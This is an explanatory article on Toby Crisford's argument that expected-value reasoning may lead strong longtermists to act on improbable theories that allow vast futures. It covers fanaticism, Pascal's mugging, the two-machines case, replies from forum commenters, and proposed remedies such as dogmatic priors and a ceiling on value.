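# Toby Crisford on fanaticism, expected value and the case for reducing existential risk

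## Expected value, very large futures and tiny probabilities

Toby Crisford posts as tobycrisford on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. His post "Should strong longtermists really want to minimize existential risk?" raises a problem about how to weigh unlikely theories of the world when the future may be enormous. His other known post is "Against Anthropic Shadow".

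An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who think the far future matters most usually conclude that reducing such risks should come before almost everything else. Crisford asks whether their reasoning supports that conclusion. They reason by expected value, which allows a theory that is probably false to outweigh one that is probably true if the less likely theory would allow a much bigger future.

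### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue boat can reach only one of two wrecks. The crew will certainly save 10 people if they go to the first, while at the second they have a 20% chance of saving 100 people and an 80% chance of saving nobody. Counting each life as one unit, the first trip has an expected value of 10 and the second has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Expected value theory ranks options by this number, so it ranks the second trip higher, even though that trip will probably save nobody.

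Economists more often speak of expected utility, which Wilkinson distinguishes from expected value in *In defence of fanaticism*. Utility increases with value, but not necessarily in proportion. A utility function might assign less utility to the second hundred lives than to the first hundred, or level off toward an upper limit. In expected value theory, twice the value always counts for twice as much.

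### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define it more exactly as the claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here means the time after some distant point, say 100 years from now. The decisions include how a society or a philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

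This is a claim about which options are better. A companion version concerns what people ought to do. Both judge an option by the information available when someone chooses it, so a good choice can still turn out badly. Neither definition mentions expected value, though the main argument for the view relies on it. (The working paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 volume that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad edited.)

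Greaves and MacAskill compare the good that money can do in the near future with the good it can do in the far future. Their near-future example is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, they need an estimate of how many people are still to come, so they use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. The estimates depend on how far civilization spreads and whether conscious digital minds are possible.

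| Where civilization lives | Future lives, biological only | Future lives, with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

Greaves and MacAskill themselves point out that when the figures are so far apart, the largest scenario to which someone gives any credence tends to determine the average. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of future people, so it hardly matters how the other 99.99% is divided among smaller futures.

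They settle on 10²⁴ as their main estimate, which they think is too low. Because they share the worry that the whole case might depend on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, they also repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. For the last figure, they assume that humanity never leaves Earth and digital minds never exist. Even then, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸, or a million lives. On the main estimate, the same cut is worth ten quadrillion lives.

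### Bostrom's sum

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's article "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He starts from 10⁵² future lives, ten million times the largest figure in the table, as a lower bound on what a technologically mature civilization could produce. He supposes it has only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He then considers reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is a change in probability of 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.

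Multiplying it out gives

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. A reader who could not reproduce this figure asked about it in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and the reply confirmed that it should be 10³⁰. Bostrom's published figure is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect his point, since 10²⁰ is already more than ten billion times the number of people alive today.

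The conclusion also depends little on the 1%. If Bostrom had given his figure a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, the product would still be 10²⁰ lives. Someone can be very skeptical about the size of the future and still find that the calculation favors protecting it.

### Fanaticism and Dyson's Wager

Philosophers call the general pattern fanaticism. In Wilkinson's definition, take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v. Fanaticism says that there is some finite value V large enough to make the first of these options better than the second:

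- a gamble that yields V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise;
- v for certain.

It matters that we fix the probability ε and the sure good v first, and only then choose a prize V big enough to beat them. For someone who ranks options by expected value, any V above v/ε will do, because the gamble then has the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill give an example in which one option saves a thousand lives for sure and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving more. The break-even prize is 10¹⁵ lives. They set it at a quintillion, or 10¹⁸, which makes the gamble worth a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

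Only the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes matter, so the zero in the definition need not represent an empty world. The principle also covers gambles in which billions of people flourish in every outcome.

Wilkinson, who accepts fanaticism, introduces it with a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the very distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson first suggested using it for this purpose. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, our descendants might run human minds on positronium and sustain blissful lives forever. There is a minute probability that the donor's $2,000 would make this happen, leading to infinitely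 many such lives.

Under expected value theory, the donor should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wilkinson's example involves infinitely many lives, but he notes that a large enough finite number leads to the same conclusion. At those odds, any number above 10¹⁰⁰ makes the research worth more in expectation than the one life the bednets would save.

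The verdict also depends on a view about value. Wilkinson mostly works with totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total value its lives contain, with no upper limit. But he points out that many rival views have the same consequence. For example, a view that ranks outcomes by average well-being has it because a single blissful life could in principle be long enough to raise the average to any level.

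### Pascal's mugging

Dyson's Wager involves a charity, but in Pascal's mugging a stranger uses the same arithmetic to take someone's money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, introduced it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for numbers that grow extremely fast. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

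Yudkowsky was interested in why a careful reasoner could not simply give so large a threat a correspondingly small probability. One formal version of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction, sets the initial probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so making the threat bigger lowers its probability only slightly while raising the stakes enormously. He wrote that a person would dismiss the stranger, but that an AI built to reason strictly in this way would lack the instinct to do so, and the remotest chance of such a threat being real might override everything else in its calculations. He offered no solution to this problem.

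*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the case as a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. He has forgotten his gun, so he tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. He first promises to pay back ordinary sums of money, but Pascal refuses because he doubts larger offers more. Pascal puts the chance of getting back 100 livres at perhaps 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting back 20,000 much lower. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion.

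That answer may be a mistake, and it loses Pascal the argument, because he has now given the same probability to promises of every size. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return, which at Pascal's own odds comes to 100 days in expectation, a net gain of 99. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

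The name "Pascal's mugging" recalls Pascal's wager, his seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, but in the wager the reward is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the size of the probability doesn't matter. Critics can easily argue that the rewards cancel, because there are many possible gods with conflicting demands and each might offer an infinite reward. Yudkowsky observed that finite stakes do not cancel so easily. If paying the stranger makes the disaster even slightly less likely than refusing does, that small difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still gigantic. Bostrom's version also avoids relying on infinite rewards. When his Pascal says that he has come to doubt whether infinite values make sense, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

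### Why Crisford leaves infinite value out

Crisford's argument also considers only finite values, following Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), one of the first long defenses of what became strong longtermism. Beckstead's terms differ from Wilkinson's. He calls a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite gain, which is close to what Wilkinson means by fanaticism. The opposite is a timid theory, which sometimes recommends passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead uses "fanaticism" only for the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one.

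He illustrates recklessness with a shop run by God, whose goods are guaranteed genuine. For $20, a customer can buy a million extra years of life, with a 1% failure rate. A second product at the same price works only half the time, and its faded label gives the extra years as 1,000,000 followed by an unreadable number of zeros. A reckless customer waits for the shopkeeper to look up the number, because with enough zeros the second product is the better buy. Someone who is fanatical in Beckstead's sense would trade an excellent million-year life for a chance of immortality without asking how small that chance was. Beckstead can accept recklessness but finds fanaticism extremely disturbing.

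Expected value also fails to rank some options when infinite value is possible. A one-in-ten chance of endless bliss and a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of it both have infinite expected value, so a donor cannot use expected value to choose between them, although the choice seems obvious. Beckstead would like to keep such cases separate from the rest of his argument, but he also argues that, on fairly minimal assumptions, a reckless agent must be fanatical about infinities too or be inconsistent. He admits that he has no solution. He advises ignoring the problem as far as possible in practice and continuing to use expected utility theory along with his other assumptions, since nobody knows of a consistent set of principles that does better. He tentatively suggests that this is safe because, if there are ways to produce infinite value, descendants who survive and thrive will be best placed to find them.

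Crisford sums this up as a decision to drop expected value in infinite cases and switch to a timid theory. That is firmer than what Beckstead wrote, since Beckstead found serious problems with timid theories too. But this difference doesn't affect Crisford's reason for excluding infinite cases. He wants to criticize what strong longtermists actually believe, and they have already made an exception for infinities, so an objection that relied on heaven would not apply to them. His argument therefore uses futures that are vast but finite.

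### Risk neutrality and fanaticism

The cases above combine plain risk neutrality with fanaticism, and the two are easy to confuse. A risk-neutral person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the larger total. They prefer a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people to saving 50 people for certain, because the expected number saved is 100 rather than 50. People may disagree with that choice, but it does not commit anyone to a view about chances of one in a trillion. Fanaticism does commit people to such a view, because it says that however small the probability, some finite prize is large enough to make up for it.

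A person can be risk-neutral about value without being fanatical. Suppose no outcome could be worth more than a million units. Then a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth at most a millionth of a unit, and someone who multiplies value by probability will always turn down the mugger. Another person might ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold and multiply as usual for the rest.

A person can also be fanatical without being risk-neutral. Imagine someone cautious who values a rescue by the square root of the number of lives saved, so that saving a hundred times as many people is only ten times as good to her. She will refuse many gambles that a risk-neutral person accepts. But her scale has no upper limit, so a large enough finite prize can still persuade her to gamble, however small the chance of winning. She will prefer a probability ε of saving V lives to saving v lives for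 certain whenever V exceeds v/ε². To give up a thousand certain lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance, she would need a prize of more than 10²⁷ lives, while a risk-neutral person would need more than 10¹⁵.

The probabilities in Bostrom's calculation and in Dyson's Wager are so small that multiplying them by the value at stake seems to commit us to fanaticism. In his central case, a choice between two machines, Crisford gives the less likely theory a much higher probability, 1%.

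## Crisford's argument and the replies it drew

Crisford published *Should strong longtermists really want to minimize existential risk?* on 4 December 2022 (EA Forum archive, 2022). He objects to the common summary that strong longtermism means, in practice, minimizing existential risk at all costs. Bostrom put it this way in his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", where he wrote that the utilitarian goal of maximizing expected utility "can be simplified to the maxim 'Minimize existential risk!'" (quoted in the forum post *radical longtermism and a newfound sense of uncertainty*).

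Crisford thinks this summary leaves out a condition. In his view, strong longtermists are committed to minimizing existential risk on the supposition that the future could be very big. Someone who does that may accept a higher overall risk of extinction.

### The two machines

Crisford imagines that a cosmic disaster is about to end all life on Earth. Physicists have almost settled on a theory of everything, which will tell them how to build a machine that can save us. They are 99% certain of Theory A, and if it is true, Machine A will work. There is a 1% chance that Theory B is true instead, in which case only Machine B will work. We have the time and resources to build only one machine.

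The future would be enormous under either theory, but its expected value is many orders of magnitude larger under Theory B because that theory leaves open the possibility of travelling slightly faster than light, which Theory A rules out. Strong longtermism is widespread by this time, so people build Machine B.

| | Extinction risk if A is true | Extinction risk if B is true | Overall extinction risk |
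|---|---|---|---|
| Build Machine A | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Build Machine B | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The last column shows that building Machine A minimizes existential risk, but the column for Theory B shows that building Machine B minimizes it assuming the future could be very big.

Crisford gives no figure for how much bigger the future is under Theory B, so the following arithmetic is a reconstruction. Let V be the value of the future if Theory A is true and humanity survives, and let kV be its value if Theory B is true and humanity survives. Extinction has a value of zero, and the wrong machine does nothing. The expected values are then

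- 0.99 × V for Machine A;
- 0.01 × kV for Machine B.

Machine B has the higher expected value when 0.01k is greater than 0.99, that is, when k is greater than 99. A future a hundred times as good is therefore enough, and Crisford's "many orders of magnitude" suggests a much larger ratio.

Suppose k is 10,000. Machine B then has an expected value of 100V, against 0.99V for Machine A. A theory's value-weighted probability is its probability multiplied by the value at stake if it is true. Theory B accounts for 100 parts out of 100.99, or about 99% of the total. The physicists think Theory A is 99% likely, but the planners act almost as they would if Theory B were 99% likely and the two futures were equally good. They therefore accept a 99% chance of extinction when they could have had a 1% chance.

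None of this requires fanaticism, since a 1% chance is not tiny. Some aversion to risk does not necessarily change the decision either. Someone who values outcomes by their square root, like the cautious rescuer described earlier, will build Machine B if k is greater than 99², or 9,801, so she still narrowly prefers to build it at k = 10,000.

The choice has the same structure as the rescue boat's choice between two wrecks, where expected value theory also recommended the trip that would probably save nobody. Many people who would accept that recommendation will find this one much harder to accept, because here everyone will probably die, leaving no later decisions to make up for it. But the expected value calculation already includes the loss of those later decisions and lives under both theories, and the loss is 10,000 times greater under Theory B.

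Even under a single theory, the option with the lowest existential risk can have lower expected value than a riskier one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioweapons from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilization 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it, so the riskier option is better. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues more generally that altruists should also try to influence the values and institutions that this century might lock in. These arguments concern how good the future will be if we survive, whereas in Crisford's case both machines are attempts to prevent extinction, and the disagreement is about which theory to rely on when choosing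 between them.

### Acting as if the second law were false

Crisford concludes from the machines that strong longtermism commits people to finding whichever theory allows the biggest future and, if that future is big enough, acting as though the theory were correct. He calls this "adopting" a theory, which doesn't require believing it.

This is slightly too simple, because a theory's probability still matters. Suppose the physicists also give a 1-in-10,000 chance to a Theory C, taken from Theory A's share, and that the future under Theory C would be ten times as good as under Theory B. With k at 10,000, Theory C has a weight of 0.0001 × 100,000V, or 10V, while Theory B has 100V. The planners should still build Machine B, even though the future is largest under Theory C. Crisford's condition that the future be "large enough" covers this case, since Theory C would outweigh Theory B if its future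 were worth more than a million times V. But if there is no limit on how large a future we can consider, some theory with a tiny probability can always outweigh the others, and the argument then does depend on fanaticism.

His main real-world example is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, so a civilization will eventually run out of usable energy. Crisford regards the law as one of the scientific principles least likely to turn out wrong. But nobody can rule out a counterexample, and the law puts strict limits on how big the future can be. He concludes that strong longtermists should act as if it will turn out to be false, and do the same with any other physical limit on growth, such as the rule that information cannot travel faster than light.

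Some people on the internet claim to have built machines that violate the second law of thermodynamics, and scientists have mostly ignored them. Crisford suggests that if strong longtermists ought to act as if the law is false, perhaps they should give more weight to these amateurs and less to the scientific establishment.

Crisford himself says this may go too far. If the second law is false, mainstream physicists are more likely than a random YouTuber to discover that. His caution is reasonable, because even if we assume the scientific consensus is wrong about a law, we still don't know which of its critics is right. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the law is false, and a one-in-a-billion chance that a particular amateur has built a machine that breaks it. If we assume the law is false, the chance that the machine works rises to one in a thousand.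 That is a million times higher than before, but the machine still almost certainly doesn't work, and a physics laboratory may well be a better place to look.

Crisford still maintains that strong longtermists should act as if someone will one day break the second law of thermodynamics or travel faster than light. He finds it hard to believe that assuming something so fundamental and unlikely would make no practical difference, though he does not identify a decision it would change.

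His last example is about human coordination. Humanity will surely have to coordinate well to spread through the galaxy, so someone who assumes that the future could be enormous will also tend to assume that humanity is good at solving global problems together. That assumption could change which existential risks they think are most urgent. This example is more plausible than the one about thermodynamics, because reasonable people already disagree about how well humanity coordinates, and their views affect what they work on.

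Crisford intends the post as a critique of strong longtermism, not as a case for giving up the second law. He concludes that possible futures with enormous numbers of digital minds should count for less in setting priorities than they do in the standard strong longtermist framework. Newberry's scenarios show why he singles these futures out. If civilization fills the Milky Way, digital minds multiply the number of future lives by a billion, so a theory that allows such minds needs a probability of only about one in a billion to outweigh one that doesn't. Crisford does not say how much less these futures should count, or what rule should replace expected value.

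### The option-value reply

The most substantial objection in the comments is that the two goals may conflict in principle but are unlikely to conflict in practice. The commenter agreed that the size of the future matters, but asked Crisford for examples of a real conflict. The commenter could think only of cases involving anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that we exist as observers, and it was unclear whether these would affect any decision.

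The commenter argues from option value, the value of keeping future choices open until more is known. Whatever the universe is like, and even if we are living in a simulation, our descendants can make the most of it only if they exist. Preventing an existential catastrophe keeps that possibility open under every theory, so we don't need to know which theory is true before we start working to prevent one.

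Crisford answered with two examples from his post. The first was that strong longtermists might trust the scientific consensus less, though he again allowed that this could go too far. He thought the second was more relevant to actual decisions, because overestimating humanity's ability to coordinate might make someone less worried about climate change. He conceded that the post was much less convincing without a clear-cut real case, and that this was possibly a reason to worry less about the issue. But he still felt it must matter for decisions if "allows for a strong future" almost always beats "probably true" as a reason for adopting a belief.

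The commenter is right about any act that reduces the risk under every theory. For example, a program to find asteroids on a collision course with Earth lowers the risk of extinction by about the same amount whether or not anything can travel faster than light. A strong longtermist who gives 99% of the weight to faster-than-light travel will support the program, and so will someone who thinks such travel is impossible. The same is true of most of what people could do today about the second law, because even if the law is false, humanity has to survive long enough to discover this and use it.

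The reply fails when different theories call for different acts, as they do in the machine case. Survival would keep our options open whether Theory A or Theory B is true, but we have to choose between surviving if A is true and surviving if B is true. Option value is a reason to want both, but it doesn't help us choose between them.

The conflict also arises in less stark choices than the one between the machines. Suppose two projects compete for the same money, with the same probabilities as before and k again at 10,000. The first lowers the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points if Theory A is true and by 1 point if Theory B is true. The second lowers it by 1 point if Theory A is true and by 2 points if Theory B is true.

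| | Average reduction in extinction risk | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points under A, 1 under B | 1.99 points | 1.02V |
| 1 point under A, 2 under B | 1.01 points | 2.01V |

Both projects reduce the risk under both theories, so both preserve option value. But the project that does almost twice as much to prevent extinction has only about half the expected value. The break-even point is again k = 99.

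So the disagreement depends on an empirical question, whether real projects resemble the asteroid program or these two. Crisford's case would be much stronger with a pair of actual projects whose ranking depends on how large the future could be, but nobody in the thread supplied one. Another commenter wasn't sure what actual examples anyone could give, but suspected a connection with existential risks from technology. Someone also linked Derek Shiller's post "Fanatical EAs should support very weird projects". When Crisford asked whether any comment there described precisely the same issue, that person had none in mind.

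*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, another post on the forum, describes a separate limit on the argument that we should ensure survival now and let future people decide what to do, for example whether to colonize space. The argument works only if those people choose well, and we cannot rely on them to do so. The post recommends spending some effort on making the future better if humanity survives, and it explicitly does not suggest increasing the risk of extinction. This limit is a problem for anyone who treats survival as sufficient, but it doesn't help to choose between Machine A and Machine B.

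### Many worlds and afterlives

Another commenter found no "rational or emotive force" in the claim that strong longtermists should act on the theory with the largest future, and gave two cases where it has strange implications. In a quantum multiverse, quadrillions of timelines might branch off every microsecond. The future would then be very large, but our decisions would seem irrelevant because we would make every possible decision in some branch. The second case was religion. The largest futures may be infinite afterlives, so the commenter asked whether strong longtermists should adopt Christian metaphysics.

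Crisford agreed that these results were strange and replied that this was the point of his post. He said strong longtermists cannot reject them without also rejecting the core logic that leads them to give the long term such enormous priority. He therefore took the strange cases as a reason to doubt strong longtermism, while the commenter had taken them as a reason to doubt Crisford's description of it.

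He also said that both examples probably fell under the infinite cases he had set aside. That reply works for an eternal afterlife but less well for the multiverse, because quadrillions of branches per microsecond still add up to a finite number over any finite time.

He also argued that if making every decision somewhere in the multiverse means that no decision matters, this is a problem for every decision theory, not just expected value theory. He doubted that it does mean this, since we might make the right decision in more branches than the wrong one. He compared the worry to the thought that our choices are irrelevant in a deterministic universe because the outcome is already fixed. He doesn't think determinism should be a problem for decision theory, and he sees no reason to treat many worlds differently.

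### A choice nobody can calculate

The last objection in the thread was that the discussion stays abstract because nobody can put real numbers on it. The commenter compared doing AI safety research at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with working to make AI more capable at OpenAI. Safety research might prevent extinction, but a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what people want, could bring about a greater future. The commenter did not think anyone could calculate which job was better in expectation, so people reasonably assume that a future with aligned AI is better. The commenter therefore saw Crisford's problem as only a theoretically possible Pascal's mugging, but still considered it a good argument against strong longtermism.

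Crisford did not answer this comment. The example has much the same form as his machines, with an unlikely theory on which the future is larger and an act that makes sense only if that theory is true. The commenter avoids the problem by declining to do the calculation, which is sensible but harder for a strong longtermist to justify. The argument for strong longtermism also multiplies small probabilities by vast futures, using very uncertain numbers, so its supporters need a reason to reject that kind of calculation when it favors something other than reducing existential risk.

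The comparison with Pascal's mugging fits Crisford's case about the second law, where the probability is minute, but not the one about the machines. A theory that physicists think is 1% likely is not like a stranger's claim to have magical powers.

### The dogmatic solution

Crisford has since commented on the forum about cluelessness, the problem of having no reasonable basis for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. He returned to fanaticism in a post, "What is so wrong with the 'dogmatic' solution to recklessness?", which the reading list on the EA Forum's *Fanaticism* page dates to 11 February 2023. In it, he considers changing the probabilities instead of how we combine them with value.

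The post starts from *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020), which shows that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. All three properties are unpalatable, but Crisford thinks it is obviously not irrational to refuse to hand a Pascal's mugger your wallet, and he suggests that dogmatism is the most promising way to justify refusing.

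Under the dogmatic rule, the prior probability we assign to a scenario, before looking at the evidence, is inversely proportional to how much good or harm our action could do in it. A promise of a thousand times as many happy days starts out a thousand times less likely to be true, so the mugger can't raise the expected value of his offer by naming a larger number. Solomonoff induction lowers the probability far too slowly to have this effect.

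The same rule could reverse the decision about the machines. If the physicists arrived at 1% for Theory B without considering how large the future would be if it were true, a dogmatist would divide the odds of Theory B by k. Its larger future multiplies its weight by k, so the two changes cancel, leaving a weight of 0.01 against 0.99. Machine A is then the better choice however large k is. If the 1% already takes the size of the future into account, the rule changes nothing and Machine B is still the better choice.

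The drawback is that the size of the mugger's promise alone has to make us extremely confident that he is lying or mistaken. The rule also makes a theory of physics less likely the more people could live if it were true, though that number has no obvious connection with whether the theory is true. Crisford also considers giving zero probability to any scenario in which we could affect infinite value. That would remove the problems with infinity, but a probability of zero stays at zero whatever evidence comes in, so someone who followed this rule could never find out that we can affect infinite value, even if we can.

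## Accepting, capping or ignoring long shots

Crisford's dogmatic rule lowers the probability we assign to large promises, but three better-known answers don't change the probabilities. We can accept that a long shot is sometimes the best option, cap the value an outcome can have, or treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions.

### A chain of good trades

The usual case for accepting fanaticism starts with a series of trades. Suppose someone is certain to get one more year of happy life. They can swap it for a 99% chance of ten years, then swap that for a 98.01% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability of winning by only 1% of its current level. After 459 trades, they have a 0.99% chance of living 10⁴⁵⁹ years and a 99.01% chance of dying at once. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, each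 trade cuts the probability by only 0.1%, and after 50,000 trades the probability is below one in 10²¹.

If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure year. The chain can continue to any probability above zero, so anyone who accepts both assumptions is reckless. A timid person refuses one of the trades, even if the prize grows by a factor of a trillion instead of ten. The remaining option is to give up transitivity, by accepting every trade but denying that the last gamble is better than the sure year. The well-known problem with this is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap, and can keep going round the circle until their money runs out.

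Beckstead and Thomas have an argument that makes timidity harder to defend. Suppose we have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and we can alter the rescue so that, when it goes ahead, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 the other 1%. This is surely better, since at worst it saves one fewer person. We then keep making the same kind of change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise save nobody. If each change was an improvement, this is better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory has to reject some trade of this form.

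### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. He adapts an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit to the view that we should maximize average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen works through the reasoning in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, using a distant planet instead of Egypt. In a simplified version, a safe option creates one happy life for certain, while a risky option has a one in 1,000 chance of creating 1,001 happy lives and otherwise creates none. Suppose an unknown fact with 1,000 equally likely answers determines whether the risky option succeeds, and is also linked to how many happy lives there were in Egypt.

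| Answer | Happy lives in Egypt | Total with the safe option | Total with the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,000 | 999 |

With the safe option, the total is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The risky option has the same possible totals, except that 1,001 replaces 1,000. The risky option therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching 1,001. Philosophers call this stochastic dominance, and almost everyone agrees that it makes an option better.

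So the risky option is better when we include Egypt. If Egypt is irrelevant because we can't change it, the risky option must also be better when we leave Egypt out. The same table with a trillion rows would show that a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion and one lives is better than one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either reject stochastic dominance or say that the Egyptians affect what we should do now. The link between Egypt and the gamble is contrived, but Wilkinson shows that a suitable kind of uncertainty about the past has the same effect without any link.

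He also has a version about ancient India, which is harder to dismiss. Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance may prefer the risky option while unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they already know they will no longer prefer it once they hear what archaeologists discover, whatever that is.

Opponents can reply that these principles create problems for fanatics too. Kosonen uses the St. Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and creates 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of flips. Every possible result is finite, but the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + ... without end, so a fanatic would rather have a ticket for the game than any result it can produce. Suppose she has a ticket for a slightly better game that adds one life to every result. Once she sees her result, she will pay $100 to exchange it for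 a ticket to the ordinary game. She can foresee this, so she will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, although she could have kept her original ticket for nothing by declining every offer.

Kosonen considers the debate unresolved, partly because it is unclear whether a problem with infinitely many possible results has any bearing on finite choices. The Egyptian table has finitely many rows, so this problem can't arise there. But a defender who relies on that difference needs a reason to think remote events are irrelevant in finite cases but not in infinite ones.

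Someone who accepts fanaticism should build Machine B if the future under Theory B is large enough. They should also act as if the second law of thermodynamics were false whenever that would change a decision.

### Very weird projects

In a post on weird projects, which someone linked in Crisford's thread, Derek Shiller argues that fanatics should go much further than this. For example, on a simple many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, certain events split the universe in two, which might double all the value in it. Shiller gives this at least a one-in-a-quintillion chance of being right. If it is, causing 1,000 splits in a row would multiply the value of the world by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Dividing by a quintillion still leaves an expected gain of a factor of around 10²⁸³, far more than any ordinary charity could achieve. He also suggests converting people to whichever religion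 offers the best chance of a vast reward, and paying researchers to look for even stranger possibilities.

Shiller doesn't want anyone to do these things. He accepts the arguments that a complete and consistent decision procedure must be fanatical, and concludes that it is sometimes unreasonable to be rational. A person might have to choose between devoting their life to a religion they think is almost certainly false and drawing an arbitrary line between two gambles that nobody will ever offer them. Shiller thinks it is reasonable to draw the line, even if it is irrational. This describes how many people react, but it doesn't tell us which long shots are unreasonable. Shiller would probably not ignore a chance of one in a thousand, and would ignore at least some chances of one in a trillion.

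Carl Shulman replied in the comments that Shiller had considered the possibility of enormous consequences for some acts but not others. If perpetual motion or the creation of new universes is possible, an advanced and stable civilization is far more likely to achieve it than someone acting on a hunch today. A fanatic who looked for the most likely way to achieve an enormously valuable outcome would therefore reject any plan with an obviously foolish step.

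This is a good answer to the idea that strong longtermists should fund amateur inventors of perpetual motion machines. But like the option-value reply to Crisford, it doesn't help the planners choose between their two machines. Shulman himself prefers a ceiling on value.

### A ceiling on value

Capping value is the most direct way to avoid fanaticism while still ranking options by expected value. There is also a good theoretical case for a cap, since Kosonen notes that the standard sets of axioms for expected utility theory typically require utility to be bounded. A cap gives the St. Petersburg game a finite expected value that some of its outcomes exceed, so nobody has to pay to avoid a later exchange.

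Suppose the future under Theory A has a value of 1, so Crisford's Machine A has an expected value of 0.99. If no future can be worth more than 50, Machine B has an expected value of at most 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, however many people could live under Theory B. Machine A has the higher expected value under any ceiling below 99. With a ceiling of 1,000, Machine B's could be higher, because Theory B's future could then be worth several hundred.

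This condition is demanding, because the future under Theory A has to be more than 1% as good as the best possible future. The possibility that the second law is false is much easier to deal with. If its probability is one in a million, any ceiling below about a million stops it from outweighing everything else.

Capping value makes us nearly indifferent between good outcomes and vastly better ones. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a scale on which 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life is already very close to the ceiling. Someone chooses between two bets on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first bet pays 10¹⁰ happy years and the second pays 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, the first brings an hour of misery and the second brings an hour and one second. The additional happy years are worth almost nothing on this scale, so the extra second of misery makes the first bet better. This conclusion is very hard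 to accept, and it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

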